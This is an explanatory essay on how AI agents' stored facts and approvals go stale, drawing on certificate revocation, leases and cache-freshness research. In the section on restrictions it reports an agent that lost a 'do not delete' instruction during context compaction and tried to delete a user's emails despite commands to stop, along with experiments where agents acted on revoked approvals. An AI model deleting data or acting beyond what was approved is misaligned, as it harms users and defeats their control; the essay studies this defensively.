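# Expiry, revocation and staleness of the facts and permissions that long-running AI agents hold

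## What agents hold that can go out of date

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by reading files, sending messages, running code or making purchases. A long-running agent does this over many steps or sessions and keeps state between them, so what it does on Thursday depends partly on what it read, and what someone allowed it to do, on Monday. Companies now sell such agents to the public. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one product, OpenAI's Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user closes the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

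Some of the facts and permissions an agent holds will become stale, meaning that they stop being valid while the agent still relies on them. For example, a file changes after the agent has read it, or the person who gave a permission changes their mind. The agent's own records may stay the same when this happens, so the agent carries on as before unless something prompts it to check.

### What an agent carries

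The most immediate information an agent holds is the text in the model's context window, which is everything the model can read when it picks its next action: the user's instructions, the conversation, and the output of earlier tool calls. Tool output doesn't update after the call, so a bank balance the agent looked up at nine o'clock stays the same in the text even if the actual balance changes. Long jobs overflow the window, and the usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far, the software around it discards the original text, and the agent continues from the summary.

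Outside its context window, the agent keeps memories in files or databases, such as a user's preferences or a procedure that worked once. It also holds credentials such as access tokens, which are strings that a service accepts as proof of permission. It may hold saved approvals, from a single "yes, send it" to a standing rule that allows every action of some type. It may have scheduled jobs that will start next week without a new request. It may also have handed parts of the work to other agents, which carry their own copies of these facts and permissions.

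*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, treats all of this as one object, persistent state. Under its definition, an agent that wakes once a day is "always-on" if it acts on state from earlier days, while an agent that runs without pause but wipes its state between requests is not. Wiping state is a crude safeguard that prevents an agent from acting on last month's permission, and the agent loses that safeguard once its designer lets state persist.

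### Monday's approval, Thursday's deployment

Suppose that on Monday a release manager approves an agent's request to deploy version 7 of a program to customers. The agent must first run tests and wait in a queue, so it deploys on Thursday. The approval is a grant, which is a permission from someone entitled to give it. The facts that a grant or a conclusion depends on are its premises, and one premise of this approval is presumably that version 7 is the current version. The deployment is the commit, the moment when an action takes lasting effect. By then the approval may have failed in any of four separate ways.

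An approval expires when it stops being valid at a time fixed in advance. If it is valid until six on Wednesday evening, anyone with a copy of it and a working clock can tell whether it has expired.

The manager may have revoked the approval. Revocation is a later decision to end validity before any fixed end time. If she changes her mind at noon on Tuesday and records this in the approval system, the agent's copy still reads "approved", and inspecting the program will not reveal the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works through such a deployment. The program file, the target and the specification stay the same after the revocation, so a version check passes and the service delivers the file against its owner's policy.

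An approval can go out of date without anyone withdrawing it, because a premise behind it has failed. For example, a manager may approve deployment of version 7 of a program, which version 8 then replaces. The agent may now deploy the outdated version or, worse, use the approval to deploy version 8, which the manager has never seen. The failed premise can also lie outside the thing approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves payment of an invoice, after which the vendor is blocked. The invoice has not changed, but the approval should no longer authorise the payment.

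An approval can also go out of date because its purpose has lapsed. Version 7 might exist only to add a page for a sale that ended on Wednesday night. On Thursday the approval has not expired, the manager has not revoked it, and version 7 is still the latest. But deploying it is pointless, and harmful if the page offers prices that the shop no longer honours. This is probably the hardest failure for software to detect, since an approval record that lists only an object, an approver and a date gives it no purpose to check.

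Whether version 8 or the end of the sale ends the approval depends on what the manager meant. If she approved version 7 unconditionally, the approval still stands on Thursday. A reader can't tell which she meant from a record that reads only "deploy: approved", so it is worth writing down the premises and end conditions when someone gives the approval.

A re-verification trigger is anything that makes a system check a held fact or grant again. A clock is enough for expiry, but revocation needs either a signal from the approval system or a query to that system when the agent tries to deploy. Contrary evidence, such as a version 8 in the repository, can reveal a failed premise, but only if the agent looks there and makes the connection. The staleness window is the time from when a fact or grant stops being valid until the holder, or the service it acts on, stops relying on it. If approval is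 revoked at noon on Tuesday and the agent deploys the new program at nine on Thursday morning, the window has been open for 45 hours when the program goes live. Designers can shorten the window by limiting how long an agent may trust a copy, but this adds checks and interrupts work.

### Time of check to time of use

Programmers already have a name for acting on an outdated check. In a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, a program relies on a check that was correct when made but no longer holds when the action takes effect. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the classic case. A program with administrator rights checks with the operating system whether an ordinary user may write to a file. The check passes, but before the program opens the file by name, an attacker replaces it with a link to another file that the user may not write to. The program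 then writes to that file. MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check. Shortening the interval between check and use makes an attack harder but does not fix the problem.

Agents add their own intervals between reading a fact and relying on it, because the model reads and reasons between tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and found that 56 included a call that relies on data from an earlier call still being current. The count doesn't show how often anything went wrong. In the Slack tasks, combining such pairs of calls into a single tool cut the average interval from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Combining calls would do little for the deployment, where the interval consists of test runs and a queue.

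Ordinary change can invalidate an approval between check and use, even without the attacker that security research usually assumes. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They took approvals that were correct when checked and tested the same proposed actions against the system's state eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer valid, depending on the system. Eight steps take two seconds in a system that acts every quarter of a second, but the length of a step can differ between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank the five. Shraga and colleagues propose a "freshness contract", which requires an approval to be correct when checked and still valid when used. They also measure an approval's age from the observation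 behind it, not from the verdict. By that measure, Monday's approval was already three days old when it was given if the manager had relied on Friday's test results.

Little research has yet examined the problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, placed only two papers in its time-of-check to time-of-use category.

Checking again at the moment of use does not settle what to do when the approval system does not answer. A system fails open if it proceeds without being able to determine the current status, and fails closed if it refuses. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes test cases that fail closed but allow for recovery. A stale or revoked grant must lead to a denial, with no change to anything in the world. If required evidence is unknown but may still arrive, the system must hold the action and set a condition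 for taking it up again, a deadline, and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. If the agent lacks authority and a route to fresh approval exists, the system must escalate the request and keep the original action blocked in the meantime. Under these rules, an outage on Thursday would delay the deployment without cancelling it.

### Two opposite errors

An agent that checks too strictly for outdated facts and permissions can also drop ones that are still valid. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of deciding when a change in the records should cancel a pending approval. One took a fingerprint of the whole state and treated any change as grounds for cancelling. The other looked only at facts that the designers had declared relevant to the decision. Both caught the same 15 stale approvals in a library of 42 cases. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant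 events and no stale approval, the whole-state method made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five valid approvals, while the selective method cancelled none. The designers had listed the relevant facts by hand, so the result doesn't show whether software could identify them.

Losing a valid restriction is worse than losing a valid approval, which usually just causes a delay. An agent that no longer has the instruction "do not delete" behaves as if it had permission to delete. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction", as Simon Willison's weblog quotes her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records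 her report that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the incident in an experiment. Under its definition, a standing restriction stays in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, so compaction does not lift it. In 100 sessions, an agent was told to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Before compaction it deleted nothing. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue without authorising any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, but the agent still sometimes followed the task as the summary described it.

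How often restrictions get lost depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues' wider trials mostly used open-weight models and typically planted one restriction at the top of a very long history. On average, the summarisers kept only 17% of the restrictions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that 81% of users' constraints survived in 44 real coding sessions. That figure includes descriptions of what to build, which summaries lost only 6.2% of the time, while they lost instructions about what not to do or touch 36.8% of the time. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a restriction, though not correctly. An agent can also recover much of a feature request from the files it has already written, whereas a restriction may exist only in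 the conversation. Keeping restrictions apart from the summary seems to work. When Wang and colleagues extracted them separately and attached them to the compacted text, over 90% survived.

### Facts and permissions

Outdated facts and outdated permissions belong together because an agent holds both as copies, and the originals can change without the copies changing. Permissions also depend on facts. Version 8, for example, ended Monday's approval by making one of the approval's premises false. An agent has to check both the permission and the facts behind it to catch that case as well as the manager's change of mind.

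A fact goes out of date when the world changes, while a grant of permission ends when someone decides to end it. A change in the world may go unnoticed and have no exact moment, but an agent with access can check again. A grant ends at an exact moment known to the person who made the decision, but the agent cannot discover that decision by inspecting the program. The owner of the grant has to tell the agent or the service it acts on. Expiry needs no later message because the owner decides it in advance. Better observation therefore does not fully solve the problem. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, five models that received no signal of a change mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects.

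Research has concentrated on writing information to memory and retrieving it. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it. Authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, came up in 72, the fewest for any of the six properties they tracked. They call these counts a scoped estimate, not a census. When a second coder labelled a sample blind, agreement on the properties was 0.74, so the exact figure of 72 deserves little weight. The finding that authority gets the least attention is more convincing, because most of their search rounds looked for work on authority, deletion and similar topics, which should have raised the count.

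Ding and colleagues found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them dynamically, let them expire over time, or establish afterwards whether the authority behind an action was current. When a user's consent lapses, the permission based on it can stay usable for a long time because most systems cannot detect the mismatch. An access token can outlast the consent that justified it, and a job that someone authorised last week may not be permissible today. Consent can also erode gradually. Ding and colleagues give the example of a preference for fast checkout that, over many conversations, becomes permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

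Ding and colleagues consider the objection that researchers may have good reason to neglect authority, since many agents serve one trusted user and most of what they store is disposable. A wrong preference, for example, can simply be overwritten. Ding and colleagues accept this where state is short-lived, and limit their claim to state that an agent retains and can do harm with. That limit seems right, and the claim still covers a lot. An agent that keeps credentials for someone's email, files and payments between sessions does not hold disposable state, even if it has only one user.

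## Web certificates: revocation lists and shorter lifetimes

Browser makers have dealt with outdated grants for more than twenty-five years. In their case the grant is a TLS certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check such claims. TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic to https addresses.

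To get a certificate for example.com, the site's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to an authority. The authority sends back a random string. The operator publishes the string under example.com, on a web page or in the DNS, the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to do that. If the authority finds the string, it signs a certificate containing the domain name, the public key, a start date and an end date.

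When a browser later connects to example.com, it checks the certificate's signature and dates and makes the server prove that it holds the private key, all without involving the authority. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry et al., 2023) therefore describes a certificate as a form of caching. The certificate is a copy of something that was true when the authority checked, and browsers rely on it until its end date. If the operator sells example.com before then, the certificate stays the same and the old operator still has a working key. Anyone who has that key and can intercept a visitor's traffic can pose as the site.

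### Asking whether a certificate is still valid

An operator whose key has leaked can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, but informing every browser of the revocation is difficult. Ristić (2025) recounts the attempts to do so in *The Slow Death of OCSP*.

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). Each authority publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked, and browsers download the lists periodically. But a user may encounter certificates from many authorities in a day, so to be safe, a browser would have to download every list daily. Mozilla's *CRLite*, an article on the method that Firefox now uses, puts the total at about 3,000 lists and 300 MB.

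The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, lets a browser ask the certificate authority about a single certificate and get a signed answer, instead of downloading a revocation list. Browsers were slow to adopt it, so authorities put little effort into their OCSP servers, which were often slow or down once traffic arrived. A browser that refused to connect without an answer would have cut its users off from working websites. It would also have failed on hotel and airport networks that block the internet until the user logs in. Browsers therefore failed open, meaning they connected even if no answer came.

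A revocation check that fails open gives little protection against a deliberate attack. To use a stolen key, an attacker has to sit between the visitor and the site, and from there can usually block the status query too, so the browser gets no answer and loads the site anyway. The check might still catch an attacker who can redirect traffic for one site but can't block queries to the certificate authority. Google's Chrome stopped using OCSP in 2012, and Ristić thinks this made it a better browser.

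Even an answer that arrived could be out of date, because authorities prepared answers in advance and let other servers store copies. When Ristić surveyed several popular authorities, all of them issued answers valid for about seven days, and the rules allowed up to ten. An attacker who had saved the last "good" answer could replay it until it expired, so a check that was meant to be live could be about a week out of date. The queries also revealed to the authority which site a user was visiting, usually over an unencrypted connection. Mozilla found that the median query delayed the connection by 100 milliseconds.

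Stapling solved the privacy and speed problems by having the website fetch the answer and attach it to its own reply to the browser, but an attacker could still leave the answer off. A further extension, Must-Staple, was designed to fail closed. It marked the certificate so that browsers would refuse it unless a fresh answer was attached. Firefox supported Must-Staple, but Chrome and Safari never did. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, offered it for years, and its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gives another reason the extension failed. Popular web servers handled stapling so badly that a site using Must-Staple risked going offline.

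Programs other than browsers mostly don't check whether a certificate has been revoked. Ma and colleagues note that curl, a common download tool, and the libraries that programs use to call web services skip revocation checks by default. AI agents' tools often reach services through such libraries, so an agent would presumably accept a revoked certificate until it expires.

### How often certificates go stale

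Ma and colleagues sorted the events that can make a certificate untrue while it is still valid. Most are harmless. If a site switches to a new key, for example, the old one stays with the same owner. They concentrated on three events that leave a working key with someone who should no longer have it:

- A key is compromised, for example in a breach at a hosting company.
- A domain gets a new owner, and the previous owner keeps the old key.
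- A site leaves a company that managed its certificates. Content delivery networks, which serve websites from their own computers, often create and hold the keys for their customers' domains, and they still have them after a customer leaves.

Ma and colleagues used different data for each event and compared it with five billion certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, the public records in which authorities list the certificates they issue. For compromised keys, they downloaded revocation lists daily from November 2022 to May 2023 and counted revocations that gave key compromise as the reason. For changes of owner, they searched .com and .net registration records for domains that someone re-registered while an earlier certificate was still valid. For departures, they scanned the DNS daily for three months in 2022, looking for domains that pointed to Cloudflare's network one day and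 not the next.

The researchers then simulated a 90-day limit on certificate lifetimes (the maximum at the time was 398 days). For each stale certificate with a longer lifetime, they moved the end date to 90 days after the start date and counted again.

| Event | Domains newly affected per day | Median time stale | Fewer stale days with a 90-day limit | Fewer stale certificates with a 90-day limit |
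|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key compromised | 347 | 398 days | 75.2% | 1% |
| Domain changes owner | 1,214 | 90 days | 86.7% | up to 56% |
| Site leaves Cloudflare | 7,722 | 300 days | 75.3% | up to 49.5% |

The last two columns differ because one measures how long certificates are stale and the other counts stale certificates. If an owner sells a domain 30 days into a 398-day certificate, the certificate is stale for the remaining 368 days. A 90-day limit would cut that to 60 days, a fall of 84%, but there would still be one stale certificate. The limit prevents a stale certificate only if the sale comes after day 90.

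The paper's abstract and introduction are confusing on this point. The 75% in the abstract refers to stale days. The introduction gives a 42–70% fall in stale certificates and a 29–67% fall in stale days, but the results are 1–56% and 75–87%. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2024) used 1–56% and 75% in slides for the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree rules for certificates, so the introduction's figures are probably left over from an earlier draft. The abstract also gives a figure of over 15,000 newly affected domains a day. The daily counts add up to about 9,300 registered domains, or 22,400 if every subdomain is counted separately, but they come from different years, so adding them is doubtful anyway.

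The 1% for compromised keys means nearly all of those revocations came within 90 days of issue. A 90-day limit would have shortened the danger in these cases without preventing it. But the hosting company GoDaddy made over 65% of those revocations in two months of 2021, after a single breach, so the figure may reflect that breach more than stolen keys in general. The other two percentages are upper limits, since they assume nobody would have renewed the shorter-lived certificates.

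The daily counts are probably too low, because Ma and colleagues could track departures from only one network and missed domains that changed hands by direct transfer. But the counts measure opportunities for abuse, and there is little evidence of how often anyone exploits them. In a random sample of 100,000 domains whose previous owner still held a valid certificate, about 1% had links to malware or malicious pages at around the same time. The study had no data on whether anyone had used the certificates to impersonate a site. Ristić remarks that one hardly hears of attacks with stolen keys and certificates, and suggests that this is why customers never pressed for better revocation.

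### A full list inside the browser

Firefox has since made revocation lists practical. Its CRLite system keeps a compressed list of all revoked certificates in the public logs and checks each site's certificate against it when connecting. The check happens on the user's own computer, so it doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting, and an attacker has no query to block. Firefox updates the list every 12 hours. Downloads average 300 kB a day, about a thousandth of what downloading every CRL daily would take. They consist of a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between.

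CRLite saves space by storing a filter instead of a list. A filter is a data structure that can test whether an item belongs to a set without storing the items. A small filter sometimes wrongly reports a match, so CRLite uses a second one to correct such errors. An earlier design with more layers needed too much bandwidth for wide release. Mozilla turned on the new design for all desktop users from Firefox 137, and as CRLite took on 80% of the checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

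Chrome sends its users a much shorter list. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's CRLSets take up 600 kB and cover about 35,000 revocations out of four million, or roughly 1%. Google picks the entries by hand. Ma and colleagues describe the list in their slides as mainly for emergencies.

Mozilla argues that nobody can tell which revocations are the most dangerous, which makes it hard to rely on a short list of them. About half of all revocations carry no reason, and some of those probably involve a security problem that the certificate's owner didn't want to disclose. When certificate authorities do give a reason, it is often ambiguous. Ma and colleagues point out that "cessation of operation" may mean that a website has closed, which is harmless, or that a domain now belongs to someone else while a squatter still holds the old key. The CA/Browser Forum had not settled such questions by the end of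 November 2026, when it listed a ballot to "Clarify the Meaning of Revocation" as under discussion. An agent that received thousands of cancellation notices and had to guess which ones mattered would face the same difficulty. If the notices don't reliably include reasons, the safe policy is to act on all of them.

CRLite still depends on what authorities publish. Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 a database fault caused one authority's revocation lists to temporarily omit recently revoked certificates. Certificates are also listed only after someone requests revocation or the authority finds a problem itself, and a person who buys a domain may not know that the seller holds a valid certificate for it.

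### Letting the clock do the work

Because of these problems, the industry has shifted its effort from revocation to expiry. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate in steps from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. All four browser makers that voted were in favour. The ballot took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). The maximum had already fallen from 60 months in the first version of the rules to 398 days, a limit browsers had enforced since 2020.

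The Forum's main argument is the caching argument of Ma and colleagues, whom the ballot cites. A certificate describes a "point in time state of reality", and the more time passes, the more likely it is to be out of date. Revocation corrects this only if someone notices the problem, the authority revokes the certificate in time, and the browser checks. A shorter lifetime reduces how long an outdated certificate can remain valid, "independent of any additional action by any involved stakeholder". Browsers already enforce end dates reliably, and they need no network connection to do it.

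*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the successive limits on certificate lifetimes as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. The first is now in force, and the Forum's list of ballots shows none that would reverse the rest. Some certificate authorities shorten lifetimes slightly ahead of schedule. DigiCert, a large commercial authority, cut its maximum to 199 days in February 2026 and will cut it to 99 on 1 March 2027, staying one day below each limit to avoid breaking the rule by accident.

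The Forum made OCSP optional, and Let's Encrypt went further by turning off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. It now publishes revocations only as CRLs. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and the burden of running the service as another. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. Google's certificate authority also planned to drop OCSP, but it postponed the end of support to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

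Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that do without revocation data. They last 160 hours, a little under seven days, and have been generally available since January 2026. Aas (2025) said in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* that they would contain no address for either OCSP or a CRL. If the key leaks, the owner waits for the certificate to expire. An OCSP response was also valid for about a week, so an attacker who had saved one could keep using a stolen key for roughly as long. Six-day certificates provide a similar limit without a status service that has to stay up. Site owners have to choose them, and McPherrin (2026) says in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default.

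As of December 2026, Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days by default. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* set out the plan to shorten this to 45 days, and *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) confirmed in October that the next step is 64 days, in February 2027. Site owners can already select 45-day certificates.

| From | Longest lifetime the Forum allows | Let's Encrypt's default lifetime | How long Let's Encrypt reuses a domain check |
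|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 (now in force) | 200 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days | 10 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days | 10 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days | 7 hours |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days | 7 hours |

The last column concerns a second cached fact, the authority's check that someone controls a domain. The authority may reuse that check for later certificates, so a new certificate can rest on an old check. Before the ballot, an authority could reuse a check for up to 398 days and then issue a certificate for another 398, so a browser might be relying on a check more than two years old. Ma and colleagues point out that a certificate issued on an old check can be stale from the moment of issue, though they did not count these cases. Under the 2029 limits, which allow ten days of reuse, the oldest possible check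 behind a valid certificate will be 57 days old. At Let's Encrypt, this maximum age will fall from 120 days now to 45 days and seven hours in 2028.

Let's Encrypt chose a seven-hour limit on reusing domain checks partly because it removes the need for a separate procedure to recheck CAA records. Domain owners can publish these DNS records to name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. Let's Encrypt already has to look at the CAA record again if a domain check is more than seven hours old.

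Short lifetimes for agents' approvals would raise the same question of what a renewal checks. If a system renewed Monday's deployment approval every morning by copying the previous day's "yes", the approval would always have a fresh date, but the system would never detect that version 8 had come out. The section on leases covers how short a lifetime should be.

### The cost of renewing

Expiry fails closed, so a site that misses a renewal becomes unreachable for most visitors even if no key has been stolen and the domain still belongs to the same owner. Operators had to renew a 398-day certificate successfully about once a year, but they have to renew a six-day certificate every few days.

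Nobody can keep renewing short-lived certificates by hand for long, so they depend on automation, and older scripts may assume longer lifetimes. Let's Encrypt warns that a script set to renew every 60 days will fail once certificates last 45, and tells operators to search their scripts for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83. It advises renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime, which leaves a margin of 30 days on a 90-day certificate, 15 days on a 45-day one, and about 53 hours on a 160-hour one.

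An outage at the authority uses up part of that margin. On 21 July 2025, Let's Encrypt could not issue certificates for nearly eight hours. Its *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) attributes the failure to an upgrade to the last of four DNS servers, which left the whole group unable to look up outside domains. Eight hours is about 1% of a 30-day margin but 15% of a 53-hour one. After about two and a half hours, Let's Encrypt restored partial service for customers whose domains it had already checked. This fallback relied on reusing old checks, so far fewer customers will be able to benefit from it once reuse is limited to seven hours.

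The next halt was deliberate. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt learned that certificates linking its new root keys to its older, more widely trusted ones lacked a field stating what the keys are for, which the rules had required since June 2025. *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), its incident report, says that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates, changed its configuration so that new ones would not depend on the faulty links, and then resumed. VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* reports that the halt lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC.

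Websites' existing certificates stayed valid, so most site owners would have noticed nothing. The halt affected those who needed a new certificate that evening. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations due to Lets Encrypt Outage* (2026) reports trouble with operations on its cloud databases, presumably because setting up or changing a group of database servers can require new certificates. Let's Encrypt then revoked and reissued the faulty links, and recommended early renewal to customers on two of its optional plans, including the six-day plan. Many didn't need to read the notice, because their software checks when to renew through Let's Encrypt's ACME Renewal Information service, which already listed the affected certificates for immediate renewal. An authority can use such a service to bring a renewal forward, but only if the site's software checks it.

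A site can keep a second certificate authority as a backup, but the backup can fail too. Later the same month, Duke University could not get certificates from Sectigo, a commercial authority, even by automated request, according to Duke OIT's *SSL Certificate Issuance* (2026).

Renewal can also fail while appearing to succeed. APNIC's *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance* (2026) describes a site whose software renewed on schedule with a newer type of key, but left out the intermediate certificate that connects the site's certificate to the authority's root. A browser that doesn't already have a copy of the intermediate certificate can't verify the site. An alert that only checks whether the renewal ran would miss this, so a monitor should connect to the site as a visitor would.

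TWCA, from Taiwan, was among the authorities that abstained from the Forum's vote. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes its objection that the cut from 100 days to 47 was "too drastic" and its fear that sites unable to automate might go back to unencrypted HTTP. Those sites would have some reason to, since a browser's warning about an HTTP page is easier to overlook than its warning about an expired certificate. The Forum can reply that its rules have always obliged authorities to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so every site should already be able to replace one in a day, though it admits that practice has not kept up. It also says the schedule runs to 2029 and leaves room for changes because nobody could work out all the effects in advance.

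Automatic renewal can also undermine the purpose of short certificate lifetimes. Ma and colleagues point out that someone who renews a certificate by hand would probably stop when planning to sell the domain, while a forgotten script keeps renewing it. If the script last renewed the certificate the day before the sale, the seller holds a valid certificate for the buyer's domain for nearly the certificate's full lifetime.

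## Leases and time-to-live: how long to trust a copy

The CA/Browser Forum chose 47 days by vote. In simpler cases, one can calculate how long to trust a copy from how often the original changes, how much work a check takes and how much harm an outdated copy does. Gray and Cheriton (1989) did this in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A computer that checks with the server before every read never uses an outdated copy, but in the system they studied, these checks made up 30% of the server's traffic.

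### What a lease guarantees

In their scheme, the server sends each file together with a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time the computer holding the lease may read its copy without checking with the server, because the server guarantees that the file won't change without the holder's approval. Before saving a new version, the server asks every holder for approval, and each holder that approves discards its copy. If a holder doesn't answer, perhaps because it has crashed, the server waits for that holder's lease to run out before saving. A holder whose lease has run out must renew it before reading the file again, and receives the new version if there is one.

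A copy under a valid lease is therefore never stale, but the owner may have to wait before changing the original. A server that restarts after a crash must still honour the leases it granted earlier. The simplest way is to block all changes for the length of the longest lease.

The guarantee depends on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may make a change while the holder still relies on its lease. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic, because the holder renews too early. To be safe, the holder shortens the term it counts by the time the lease took to arrive, plus an allowance for the difference between the two clocks. If nothing is left, the lease makes writers wait without benefiting any reader.

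Even a short lease can eliminate most of the traffic for keeping copies consistent. Gray and Cheriton calculated from the read and write rates in their system that a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to a tenth of what checking on every read would produce. Total server traffic would then be 4.5% higher than with leases that never end. Their measurements came from a single computer recompiling a program, so the figures for heavily shared files are estimates.

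A DNS server returns an address with a time-to-live, the number of seconds for which others may keep a copy. Unlike a lease, a time-to-live doesn't guarantee that the copy will stay correct for that long. The domain's owner can change the address a moment later without waiting or telling anyone, and existing copies stay wrong until they expire. Gray and Cheriton describe such copies as hints, whose users must detect and correct errors by other means. Certificates have the same weakness in browsers that don't check for revocation.

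An agent's approvals would probably need a time-to-live too, rather than a lease, because a manager who wants to stop a deployment won't want to wait for the agent's consent or for a lease to run out. A true lease better suits the premises an agent acts on. For example, a code repository could guarantee that version 7 will stay current for ten minutes while the agent deploys it, and hold back version 8 until that time is up.

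A system can also combine change notices with a time limit. In the Andrew file system, the server notified holders of a copy when the file changed, but if it couldn't reach a holder, it made the change anyway. Holders also contacted the server every ten minutes, which limited how long they could use an outdated copy after a notice was lost. Revocation could work the same way. A message would normally end the agent's permission at once, and an expiry time would end it if the message got lost.

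### How long a revoked grant stays usable

Suppose an agent holds a grant with lifetime T, asks the owner to renew it whenever it runs out, and receives no other signal. If the owner is equally likely to revoke the grant at any moment, the time left on the agent's copy at revocation is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The staleness window is therefore T/2 on average, and at most T plus however far the agent's clock lags behind the owner's.

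If the deployment approval had needed renewal at nine every morning, the manager's revocation at noon on Tuesday would have taken effect at nine on Wednesday. The revoked approval would have stayed usable for 21 hours instead of 45, and would have expired a day before the deployment.

### How fresh a checked copy is

Facts can change repeatedly, usually without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, studied this problem for search engines, which keep copies of web pages and revisit the originals to check for changes. They define freshness as the share of copies that match their originals, averaged over time.

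They assume that changes follow a Poisson process, which means that a page changes at an average rate λ and that a change is equally likely at every moment, whatever happened before. The probability that a copy is still correct t days after a check is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T days between one check and the next gives:

freshness = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a fact changes once every 30 days on average, a copy checked every 30 days is correct about 63% of the time. Weekly checks raise this to 89% and daily checks to 98%. Checking only as often as the fact changes on average leaves the copy wrong some of the time because some intervals contain several changes and others none, and a change goes unnoticed until the next check. Regular checks also work better than irregular ones. If checks came at random times but still averaged one every 30 days, the copy would be correct only 50%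 of the time.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the Poisson assumption by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. A daily visit can detect at most one change a day, so the test provides little evidence about very fast changes.

### Which facts to check most often

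When an agent can make only a limited number of checks, checking every fact equally often keeps its copies fresher on average than checking each one in proportion to how often it changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that this holds whenever the facts change at different rates.

They illustrate this with two items, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, when only one check is possible. A check on the slow item at midday has a one-in-two chance of coming after that day's change. If it does, the copy stays correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. The fast item changes once in every ninth of a day. A check in the middle of one of those intervals has the same chance of coming after the change, but then keeps the copy correct for only an eighteenth of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day. The expected gain from checking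 the slow item is therefore nine times as large.

The effect can be large. For a collection of 100 million pages with an average of one check per page a month, and rates of change based on their crawl, they estimated a freshness of 12% with proportional checking, 57% with equal checking and 62% with the best possible division. They also worked out the best division of five checks a day among five items:

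| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per day for the highest freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Checks per day for the lowest average age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Freshness is highest when the fastest-changing item is never checked. The allocation in the last row is instead meant to keep outdated copies from getting very old, and it gives slightly more checks to items that change faster.

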